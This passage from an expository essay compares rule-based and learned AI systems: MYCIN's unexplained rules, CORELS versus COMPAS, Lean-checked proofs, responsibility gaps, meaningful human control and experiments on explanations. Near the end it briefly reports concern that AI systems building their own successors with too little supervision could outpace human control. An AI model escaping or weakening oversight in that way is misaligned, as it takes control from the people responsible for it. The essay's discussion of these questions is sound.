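Written rules could also be hard to understand for reasons other than size. MYCIN was an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Unlike most programs of its time, it could explain its reasoning. At a prompt for a fact about a patient, a doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed the fact. Typing "WHY" again showed the next rule in the chain, so she could retrace the reasoning step by step. The computer scientist William Clancey thought this might be good enough to teach medical students.

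A written rule can be easy to read without showing why it is correct. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example from MYCIN: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning and could only repeat the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled puzzling over the rule as a newcomer to the project in 1975. He knew every word in it but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct".

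The missing reason matters most when someone ought to break the rule. A child may have an infection that could kill her and that tetracycline would cure. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to prevent stained teeth will prescribe the drug anyway, but one who knows only the rule can't tell whether it protects the child from something worse than the infection. Similarly, a loan officer may want to make an exception for someone who earns 2.5 times the repayment and has large savings. To judge whether that is sensible, she needs to know what the threshold of 3 was meant to prevent.

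Some of what the MYCIN team knew was implicit in the order of the clauses within a rule. One rule concerns meningitis in alcoholics, and an earlier clause in it requires the patient to be over 17. That clause is there to spare the doctor a pointless question about whether a small child drinks, but a reader could take it for another medical condition. The order of the rules often had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried them in the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked about one thing first only because somebody had typed that rule earlier. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules into a new system, they needed many hours with the original authors to untangle them. A bank whose lending expert retired ten years ago could not get that help.

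Clancey found that writing down the reasons for the rules was harder than it sounds. The doctors often couldn't say why their rules were correct, or came up with a justification so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't using it when they made diagnoses. It is also hard to decide where an explanation should stop. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, which is more detail than most people want. How much to include depends on what the reader knows, and by 1993 Clancey had come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on the people using it as well as on its design. If so, anyone who calls a technique comprehensible needs to say who can understand it.

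Learned rules can lack reasons too. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. Being able to read the model is valuable here because any doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be suspicious, though she would need her own medical knowledge to see the problem.

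### Secrecy, skill and the three-rule model

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning at a useful scale works in ways that don't match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may not understand it. Only the last is specific to learned systems. Publishing the code of tax software wouldn't much help a taxpayer who can't read it, though it would help someone she could hire.

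Courts in the United States use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, but its owner keeps the formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own expertise, without any standard machine-learning method. Based on her reading of its documentation, she thinks people could understand the formula if the company published it.

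Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that a learning algorithm called CORELS derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The entire model is a list of three rules, which the program tries in order:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict an arrest.

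The list predicts no arrest for anyone its other rules don't cover. On the Broward County data, its false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which experts produced and outsiders can't read. Anyone can read the list, even though an algorithm produced it.

CORELS finds such a list by minimising

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At a λ of 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the share of mistakes by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose that the best list of three rules gets 34 per cent of cases wrong and the best list of four gets 33.5 per cent wrong. Their totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so CORELS keeps the shorter one. Checking every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, but Rudin and her colleagues proved theorems that rule out most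 of them, and the search took less than a minute.

A short model has practical advantages for the person who decides the case. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, nearly three in four forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3 in 100 forms with three entries. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current offence is, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. A judge reading the three rules would see at once that the current offence isn't included. She would also see that the model predicts an arrest for every man of 18, 19 or 20, including those with no record, and might well object. The rules don't include a reason for treating a man of 20 differently from a man of 21, but she can see that they do so and ask for one.

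### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables of ages, incomes and previous offences, where she finds that simple and complex methods often do about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team more, because it let them find and correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, adds a reason to expect that readable models can be accurate. Many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and developers can look for a readable one among them.

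*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and readability as contentious. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites two comparisons. In one, on 16 tasks in drug research, opaque models were more accurate, but the loss from using readable ones was limited. The other, in public policy, found no direct trade-off. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a reply to Rudin, measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Its opaque model scored 0.917 and its readable one 0.900, so the opaque model would rank about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand.

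That is a drawback, but a small one, and a court or a bank might gladly accept it. Images and language are different. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a speech or write a program. Her case is therefore strong for loans and bail, the kind of high-stakes decisions she has in mind, and much weaker for language models.

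The second part of the reply to Rudin is that people can keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. The 2026 study tested such explanations by turning them into predictors, and the best-known method, SHAP, reached 0.895, close to the readable model. Rudin had already objected that an explanation matching the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong one time in ten, while a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. Even an explanation that makes the same predictions may use different factors. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that imitated COMPAS and included race, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The 2026 study concedes that an unfaithful explanation could produce good predictions for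 the wrong reasons, so its figures don't really answer her objection.

### Symbols as an interface

Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that people developed symbolic reasoning because neither they nor their early computers could handle the world in full detail. A traffic light, for example, reduces a complicated junction to red, yellow or green, so a driver can act instantly. Self-driving cars that track every vehicle around them might not need the light, but pedestrians, engineers and regulators would, because they can't read what is going on inside the cars. Sun expects symbols to move from the core of AI systems to the interface between the systems and people. Rules would then matter less for producing decisions and more for specifying and checking them.

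*Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies that Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in 2026, found that researchers mainly present explanations of neural networks as rule sets and decision trees. It also found that few of the studies tested these explanations on people, so whether they work as an interface between people and neural networks is largely an open question.

Sun proposes using symbols in two ways. One is to state a requirement and check that the system meets it. The other is to explain what the system did, and Sun says a useful explanation need not reproduce the internal computation. Rudin's objection applies to this second use. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the network's decision depended on something else, she may spend a year raising her income for nothing. A requirement carries less of this risk because it isn't meant to describe how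 the system works.

Mathematics is a good test of the first use. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, or on how they wrote it. If an AI system writes a proof of ten thousand lines and Lean accepts it, someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. She doesn't need to read the proof or understand the model that produced it.

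She does have to read those carefully. If the theorem is about prime numbers and the definition accidentally counts every odd number as prime, the proof may be easy and worthless, and the checker will still accept it. Formal definitions also differ from what readers expect. In Lean's main mathematics library, for instance, any number divided by zero is zero. But an expert can get through a few pages of definitions, and this arrangement is close to what Sun describes, where a learned system does the work and people control it through symbols they can read.

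A Lean proof can also be hard to understand, even though every step follows a stated rule, anyone can replay the proof, and the checker reports the line where an error occurs. Ten thousand explicit lines present much the same difficulty as XCON's rules, because a reader can check any line and still not know why the proof works. If an AI system wrote the proof, the person who publishes it may not know either.

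People can still understand such proofs if they put in the work. That same month, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and Lean certified the proof. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean's check was enough to show that the theorem was true. But a mathematician who wants to drop one of the theorem's assumptions, or use the idea on another problem, has to know what each assumption is for, just as the doctor has to know that tetracycline can stain a child's teeth before she prescribes it.

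## Does learning take away human control and responsibility?

If nobody could have known what a system would do, it may be unfair to blame anybody for the harm it causes. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this problem arises with learned systems but not rule-based ones. Philosophers have debated this ever since, mostly over how much knowledge and control a person needs to be fairly held responsible.

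### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary objects, such as a candle. If the candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects that. An operating manual, whether written or just understood, describes what a machine will do, and so passes control from the maker to the user. A machine that learns upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write a manual for behaviour it has not yet acquired.

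His argument comes down to six steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do in the light of them.
2. In a symbolic system, people can inspect the stored facts and rules at any time and correct them.
3. In a neural network, people can't read what training has stored. They can only infer it from how the network responds to test inputs.
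4. A system that goes on learning in use changes after it leaves its maker, so earlier tests don't settle how it will behave.
5. Some of the harm that such systems do is therefore harm that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted or prevented.
6. Nobody is fairly responsible for that harm.

This is the responsibility gap. Matthias did not think society could avoid it by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs couldn't do the same jobs.

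One of Matthias's examples is the software that controls a group of elevators in an office tower. It learns by trial and error where people are waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it might keep idle elevators there, and afterwards it has to adapt again. He imagines such a system leaving an executive waiting for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but not that any particular wait will be short. Its engineers can't remove every error either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

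People can often prevent a harm without predicting it, so the example is weaker than it looks. The engineers can't know which calls the software will leave waiting, but they can add a handwritten rule that sends the nearest free elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes. If they left the rule out, the executive could reasonably blame them.

Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, is no guarantee against errors. But a bus company that skips its brake checks doesn't know which bus will crash, and we still hold it responsible when one does. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the elevators. He treats this as a separate point, but many of his critics consider it the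 main one.

His other main example is a Mars rover. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, then avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on what it had recorded on Mars. But the records are a list that engineers could read if the rover sent it to Earth. The rover changes in use, as described in the fourth step, but it does not have the unreadability described in the third. Matthias himself notes that symbolic systems can also learn, by adding facts and rules to their own databases. Changing in use therefore does not make a system unreadable, and a network is unreadable even when it is frozen.

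### An expert for every machine

Matthias argues against relying on an expert to check every output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He says that hospitals need the system precisely where they have no senior pathologist, and that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. He adds that experts can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, such as a radar-based flight control system, or one that is too fast for them, such as the software for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building.

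He is right about the elevators, since nobody could approve each movement in time. But a person could review the cancer system's results. Suppose it examines 1,000 patients and flags 120. Because it rarely misses a cancer, a pathologist in a distant city could look at only those 120 patients' images, and the system would still save her most of the work.

Bolander describes software from the Danish company Corti that is useful even though an expert is always present. It monitors emergency calls and warns the call-taker on screen when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. It gives quite a number of false alarms and misses some cases, but staff who use it detect more cardiac arrests, though they also send out a few more ambulances. Bolander warns that this works only as long as the staff keep using their own judgement.

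### What remains when the model is frozen

Most learned systems in use today are frozen, so the fourth step of the argument doesn't apply to them. The third step still applies, because freezing a network doesn't make its weights any easier to read. Tests show how often a network fails and on what sort of input, but nobody can test every situation it will meet.

In June 2016 a Tesla on autopilot drove at high speed into the side of a semi-trailer. According to Bolander, the autopilot had mistaken the trailer for a highway sign that the car could pass under. In March 2019 another Tesla on autopilot had a fatal crash of the same type. An autopilot doesn't learn from a crash by itself, so people have to correct it. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the first mistake, but that is much harder to say of the second, because the problem had been public for nearly three years. The drivers were also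 partly responsible, since they had been instructed to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

With a frozen model, then, the gap shrinks to new kinds of harm that reasonable testing would have missed. Rule-based systems can cause such harms too. According to the second step of the argument, people can inspect any rule, but nobody at DEC could foresee everything XCON's 6,200 rules would do together.

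### Blaming the people who deployed it

Even if nobody could foresee a particular harm, somebody decided to use the system. Himmelreich (2019) makes this reply about autonomous weapons. He argues that commanders do control whether such a weapon inflicts harm, contrary to what the argument for a responsibility gap assumes, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Similarly, a bank manager who puts a loan model into service chooses to let it refuse people, even though she doesn't choose each refusal.

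Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Pessimists, who would drastically scale back or stop AI, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap, both assume that it does. Kiener (2025) thinks AI creates the opposite problem, an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that blaming the developer or the buyer will usually work. They imagine that a company's automated hiring system rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. The people who built, certified and bought the system may all have been unable to foresee this. Developers often can't test for a bias because their data leave out the relevant characteristic, and good overall figures can hide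 unfair treatment of a small group. The system might even be the least biased one anybody could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong.

They also give two reasons for wanting somebody to be responsible. The first is that if only the developer can be at fault, the many companies that use the system have little incentive to be careful. The second is that people set up the system that harmed April, so she, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology from someone.

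These are good reasons to arrange things so that somebody is responsible, but they don't show that nobody is. The argument from foresight is stronger, though it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Employers know by now that hiring systems can discriminate, even if they can't foresee that theirs will reject April. If a company installs one and gives rejected applicants no way to appeal, April can blame it for doing so. If it tested the system, offered appeals and still wronged her in a way nobody could have expected, there may be no one to blame. The law could still make the company pay, since liability for damages doesn't always require fault. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome such gaps in responsibility.

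Part of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The AI examples in the table come from that paper, and the rule-based examples draw on the systems and programs discussed earlier.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | A gap with AI | A similar gap with written rules |
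|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | A car crash that no single person could predict or prevent | Two teams each write a sensible loan rule, and together the rules refuse people whom neither team meant to refuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't explain her diagnosis to the patient | A doctor follows MYCIN's tetracycline rule without knowing the reason for it |
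| Public accountability | Officials explaining their actions to the public | A government relies on a private firm's AI that outsiders can't easily examine | Courts use COMPAS, which experts designed and whose formula is secret |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Engineers look only at the technical benefits | The designers of a hiring program forget about maternity leave |

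Matthias was writing about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps without any machine learning, because so many people contribute to a result that no individual is clearly at fault. They think learned systems make this worse by adding opacity. If so, returning to written rules would help with some of these gaps but would do nothing about a secret formula or a careless designer.

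### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what it would take for people to stay in control of a system that acts by itself. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but they want their account to cover cars and other machines too. They don't think being in the loop is enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light goes on takes part in every decision, but she may have too little information and too few options to affect any of them much. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

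The first is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to verify that it does. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts or the reasons were different. For example, a network that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals even when its answers were right.

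The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the time of the accident, but we trace her responsibility back to her earlier decision to drink.

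The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the bank's engineers know the loan model judges seasonal workers badly, but assume the lending staff will deal with it. The lending staff accept responsibility for refusals, but think the model is better than it is. Then nobody meets the condition, even though the bank's employees had all the necessary knowledge between them.

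The rule-based loan program does surprisingly badly on tracking, because it fails to respond to a reason that the people who wrote it care about. It refuses the applicant who earns 2.5 times her repayment however much she has saved, although large savings would probably allow her to repay.

A network that takes savings into account might do better, or it might have learned to rely on her postcode, as the other network relied on snow. The bank can check by changing one fact in an application and running it again. The score should rise if only the savings go up, and it should stay the same if only the postcode changes. The bank doesn't have to read the weights to do this, so an unreadable system can pass. But these tests cover only the changes someone thinks to make, whereas anyone who reads a short rule can see everything it depends on.

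The tracing condition is easier to meet with rules, because almost any manager can understand a rule about income. The bank can still fail it if the rule's author has retired and the manager considers the program the IT department's responsibility. Whether the learned system meets the condition depends largely on what "understand" means. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the framework deliberately leaves open whether a person must know how the system typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of its inner logic. A manager who has studied the test results of a frozen model could qualify if knowing its typical behaviour is enough, but nobody could qualify for a large network if knowledge of the inner logic is required.

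The weaker requirement seems more reasonable, because doctors are responsible for prescribing drugs even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. But this requirement is hard to meet for a system that keeps learning.

Neither condition makes a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she is in control of it. Tracking can also fail to settle what a system should do because, as Kozlovski argues, the reasons don't always favour one option. If two job applicants have quite different strengths, even a system that responds perfectly to all the relevant reasons may have no basis for choosing between them.

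### Flexibility and guarantees

Bolander thinks there is an unavoidable trade-off between flexibility and control. As developers make a system smarter, more adaptable and easier to train, people lose some control over it and can guarantee less about how it will behave. He says that for databases and electronic voting we still want to be able to prove that the software will always behave properly, so we don't always need more intelligence.

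This is convincing if control means a guarantee. A programmer can prove that the loan rule never approves anyone who earns less than 3 times the repayment, while nobody can prove that an image network will never again mistake a cake for a naked body. But people also want a system to respond to their reasons, and a more flexible system is often better at that, as the applicant with savings shows. OpenAI's further training of GPT-3 also made the model better at following instructions, which gives more control to the person who writes them, although the weights were as unreadable as before.

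A bank that replaces its rule with a network may therefore gain responsiveness but lose certainty. It can regain some certainty by setting handwritten limits on the network, like the five-minute limit for the elevators. Designers can also simplify the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane.

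### Reasons for the person in the loop

Alternatively, the system can advise and a person can decide. Baum and colleagues recommend this for many high-stakes decisions, but they argue that the person also needs to know why the system gave its advice. On a widely held view, people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it. Suppose a human resources manager, Herbert, rejects April on the advice of a hiring system that an independent body has certified. He knows that he is rejecting her, but if the advice came from a hidden bias, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. On this view, he is therefore not directly responsible for the discrimination.

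The problem is worse when Herbert and the system disagree. He reads the applications first and puts April among the best three because of her experience, grades and languages, but the system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. If he could rely on the advice only when he already agreed with it, the system would be of little use.

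With an explanation, he could compare the system's reasons with his own. If the system gave weight to April's university and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and become suspicious. He could also look at past results to see whether he or the system is usually right. But Baum and colleagues answer that the two may have equally good records, and that it's often hard to find out whether a company hired the best person.

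Their argument may excuse Herbert too easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome. Herbert chose to rely on advice whose grounds he didn't know when somebody's career was at stake. It seems fair to hold him responsible for that choice, even if we don't say he discriminated. Certification gives him a better excuse than a coin would, but April could still ask why he didn't find out more.

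The argument does give written rules an advantage in an advisory role, because the system can show Herbert the rule it applied. An explanation of a network may leave out what led to the advice, and then he would be weighing the wrong reasons. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to contain only information that the system used. They also accept that some decisions should be made without a person in the loop, because the stakes are low, as with film recommendations, or because there is no time. They think it may be right to leave a responsibility gap open if self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers.

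### Machine autonomy and human autonomy

Here, a machine is autonomous if it acts without a person directing or approving each step. A person's autonomy is her ability to run her life according to her own reasons. Giving a machine more autonomy doesn't necessarily leave people with less. A self-driving car could let a blind woman go where she likes without asking anyone for a lift. A system that only gives advice can still reduce people's autonomy if it nudges them towards choices for reasons they can't see.

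AI companies argued about both kinds of autonomy in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

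Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He said that the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks that automating these tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives, but that companies may sometimes need to slow down or stop. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its report.

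Amodei's distinction is close to the one between writing the rules and deciding a case. He would let AI decide when a car should brake, while people continue to decide democratically what AI may do. This position is coherent and explains how people could stay in control without making each decision themselves. But it isn't always clear what counts as a task. Deciding on one loan looks like a task, but if every bank used the same model, that model would largely determine who could buy a house, and nobody would have voted on its standards.

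Some of Amodei's earlier remarks also seem to go beyond tasks. Mills recalls a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested that, in one possible future economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei noted that this could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. His reply did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

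Writing software is the most awkward of his examples. Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September, and some of that work speeds up the development of the next model. Amodei himself thinks AI may need limits here, because systems that build their successors with too little supervision could improve faster than people can control them or adapt to them. The people who choose the data, the objective and the cutoff in a learned system do the job of the people who write the rules in a symbolic one. If AI takes over that job too, people will no longer be deciding the cases or writing the rules.

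## Tests of how well people understand rules and learned models

Experimenters can test Boucher's claim that people easily understand how a symbolic system reaches its decisions. They show participants rules, or the inside of a learned model, and set a task that is hard to do well without understanding them. The task may be to apply the rules to new cases, predict what the system will do, or notice when it is wrong. People who do well at one task can do badly at another, so the result can depend on which task the experiment used.

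### Michie's standard

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data, and the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong standard if it teaches a person what it has learned and she then performs better than if she had studied the data alone. At the bank, a loan officer who had read the learned rules would have to judge new applicants better than a colleague who had only studied past loan records. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this standard makes explanation an empirical question, and that AI systems that do science should aim to meet it.

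Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules instead of weights. They invented a chemistry in which some pairs of substances react and give off heat. It had the same structure as a family tree, and the hidden concept was equivalent to "grandparent", so the students had to find a two-step connection between substances. A program called Metagol learned four rules that define the concept.

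The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew Prolog, the language of the rules. The researchers asked 22 of them to work out the concept from examples. Thirteen attempted a definition. One got it right, and the researchers excluded that student's scores. The other 21 answered seven questions about the concept and got 1.76 right on average. They then saw Metagol's rules, took an equivalent test and averaged 5.24. Another 21 students did an unrelated task instead of studying the examples, then saw the rules and averaged 4.33. This was not significantly lower, so earlier practice with the examples probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement.

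These students could use rules they couldn't have found, which is what Michie asked for. But the rules were short, the concept took only two steps, and everyone could read the language. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, so guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students gave up rather than guessed. The experiment also didn't compare rules with other ways of explaining a learned model, so it provides no evidence that rules are the best way.

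An earlier experiment in the same paper gave 78 students rules for four family relations. Some saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw the same rules with meaningless labels. The familiar words made the rules easier to use, as the argument about familiar concepts predicts. Students who recognised that a set of rules meant "grandparent" got 6.56 of 7 questions right, compared with 5.04 for those who gave it a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues point out that being able to answer the questions may instead have helped students think of the name.

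The number of rules was a poor guide to their difficulty. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules, or three if the program first defines "parent". "Ancestor" takes four either way, but its definition refers to itself, because a parent of somebody's ancestor is also that person's ancestor. Only 32 of the 78 students recognised "ancestor", while 54 recognised "great-grandparent". A method such as CORELS, which penalises every rule equally, would not account for this difficulty.

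The way rules are combined also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that compared lists of rules, which have to be applied in order, with sets of rules that each stand alone. People answered questions about the sets faster and more accurately. When they described in writing what the rules picked out, they were three times as accurate with the sets. The bank's two rules about defaults and income illustrate what makes lists harder, because changing their order changes the results.

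### When an explanation makes people worse

Michie also thought that people could understand only programs within a "human window". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explains that such a program strikes the right balance between how much a person has to remember and how much she has to work out. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues looked for the limits of this window by teaching people to play a game.

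The researchers started with noughts and crosses, but the explanations had no consistent effect. The adults mostly knew how to play already, and the schoolchildren were overwhelmed. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into text and pictures.

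Its rule for winning in two moves relies on pairs. A player has a pair when she holds two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free. She should make a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none, since he can block only one of hers. Under the longer rule for winning in three moves, she should make exactly one pair, which her opponent has to block, in a way that lets her then apply the two-move rule.

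The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online. They all chose moves in 15 positions, practised on others with the correct answers, and then faced 15 more. Half of them also saw explanations during practice. The results depended on how far ahead they had to think:

- **Wins in one move:** the explanations made no clear difference.
- **Wins in two moves:** people who had seen explanations did better than those who hadn't.
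- **Wins in three moves:** people did worse after seeing the explanations than they had done before.

The one-move result is easy to understand, because a rule that tells people to make the winning move doesn't save them any work. To account for the harm, Ai and colleagues assumed that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules. They estimated the number of possibilities as

m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

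where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of patterns a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts, and j the most conditions a clause can have. In this game m was 4, and p and j were both 2. That gives 1,024 possibilities for two clauses and 1,048,576 for four. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

When the researchers asked participants to describe their strategies, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses, and a group of students rarely covered more than four. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy. Someone who remembers only half of that rule could easily play worse than someone who just looks at the board.

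The harm is plausible, but the theory has less support than the formula suggests. The researchers took the limits of two and four clauses from answers given in the same experiment, so they were bound to fit those answers fairly well. The groups were also small. The comparison among students was between seven people with explanations and two without.

Even if seven clauses were too many for the players, DEC's programmers may have been able to understand XCON's 6,200 rules. The players had to learn a new rule within minutes and use it from memory, while the programmers had years to learn the system and could look up a rule whenever they needed it. But the programmers also had to change the rules without breaking anything, a task that no experiment of this kind includes.

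In all the studies up to this point, people had worked out how to put the learned rules into words. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried using language models for most of that work. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test splits the suspects evenly, so the researchers scored each choice by how much uncertainty it would remove:

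score = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four scores 1, while a test that separates one from seven scores 0.54. The researchers then adjusted the scale so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 also read short explanations by human experts. The groups did not differ significantly on the circuits, or on two similar problems about blocked water pipes and finding a number in a list. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than those in either of the other groups. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

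Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, acted as judges. They rated the machine-written explanations above the experts' handwritten templates, which had worked in earlier studies. The judges gave higher marks for depth and detail, whereas the experts had kept to the main decision rule. Current models may well write better explanations than the early 2025 models in the study, but those explanations would have to be tested with human learners, because high marks from the judges did not predict learning. Researchers now often use language models in place of participants, because experiments with people are hard to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how a language model may predict the right answer without using the explanation.

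### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

A person who supervises a learned system doesn't have to do the task herself, but she needs some idea of what the system will do and when it will go wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested these abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model was:

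price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

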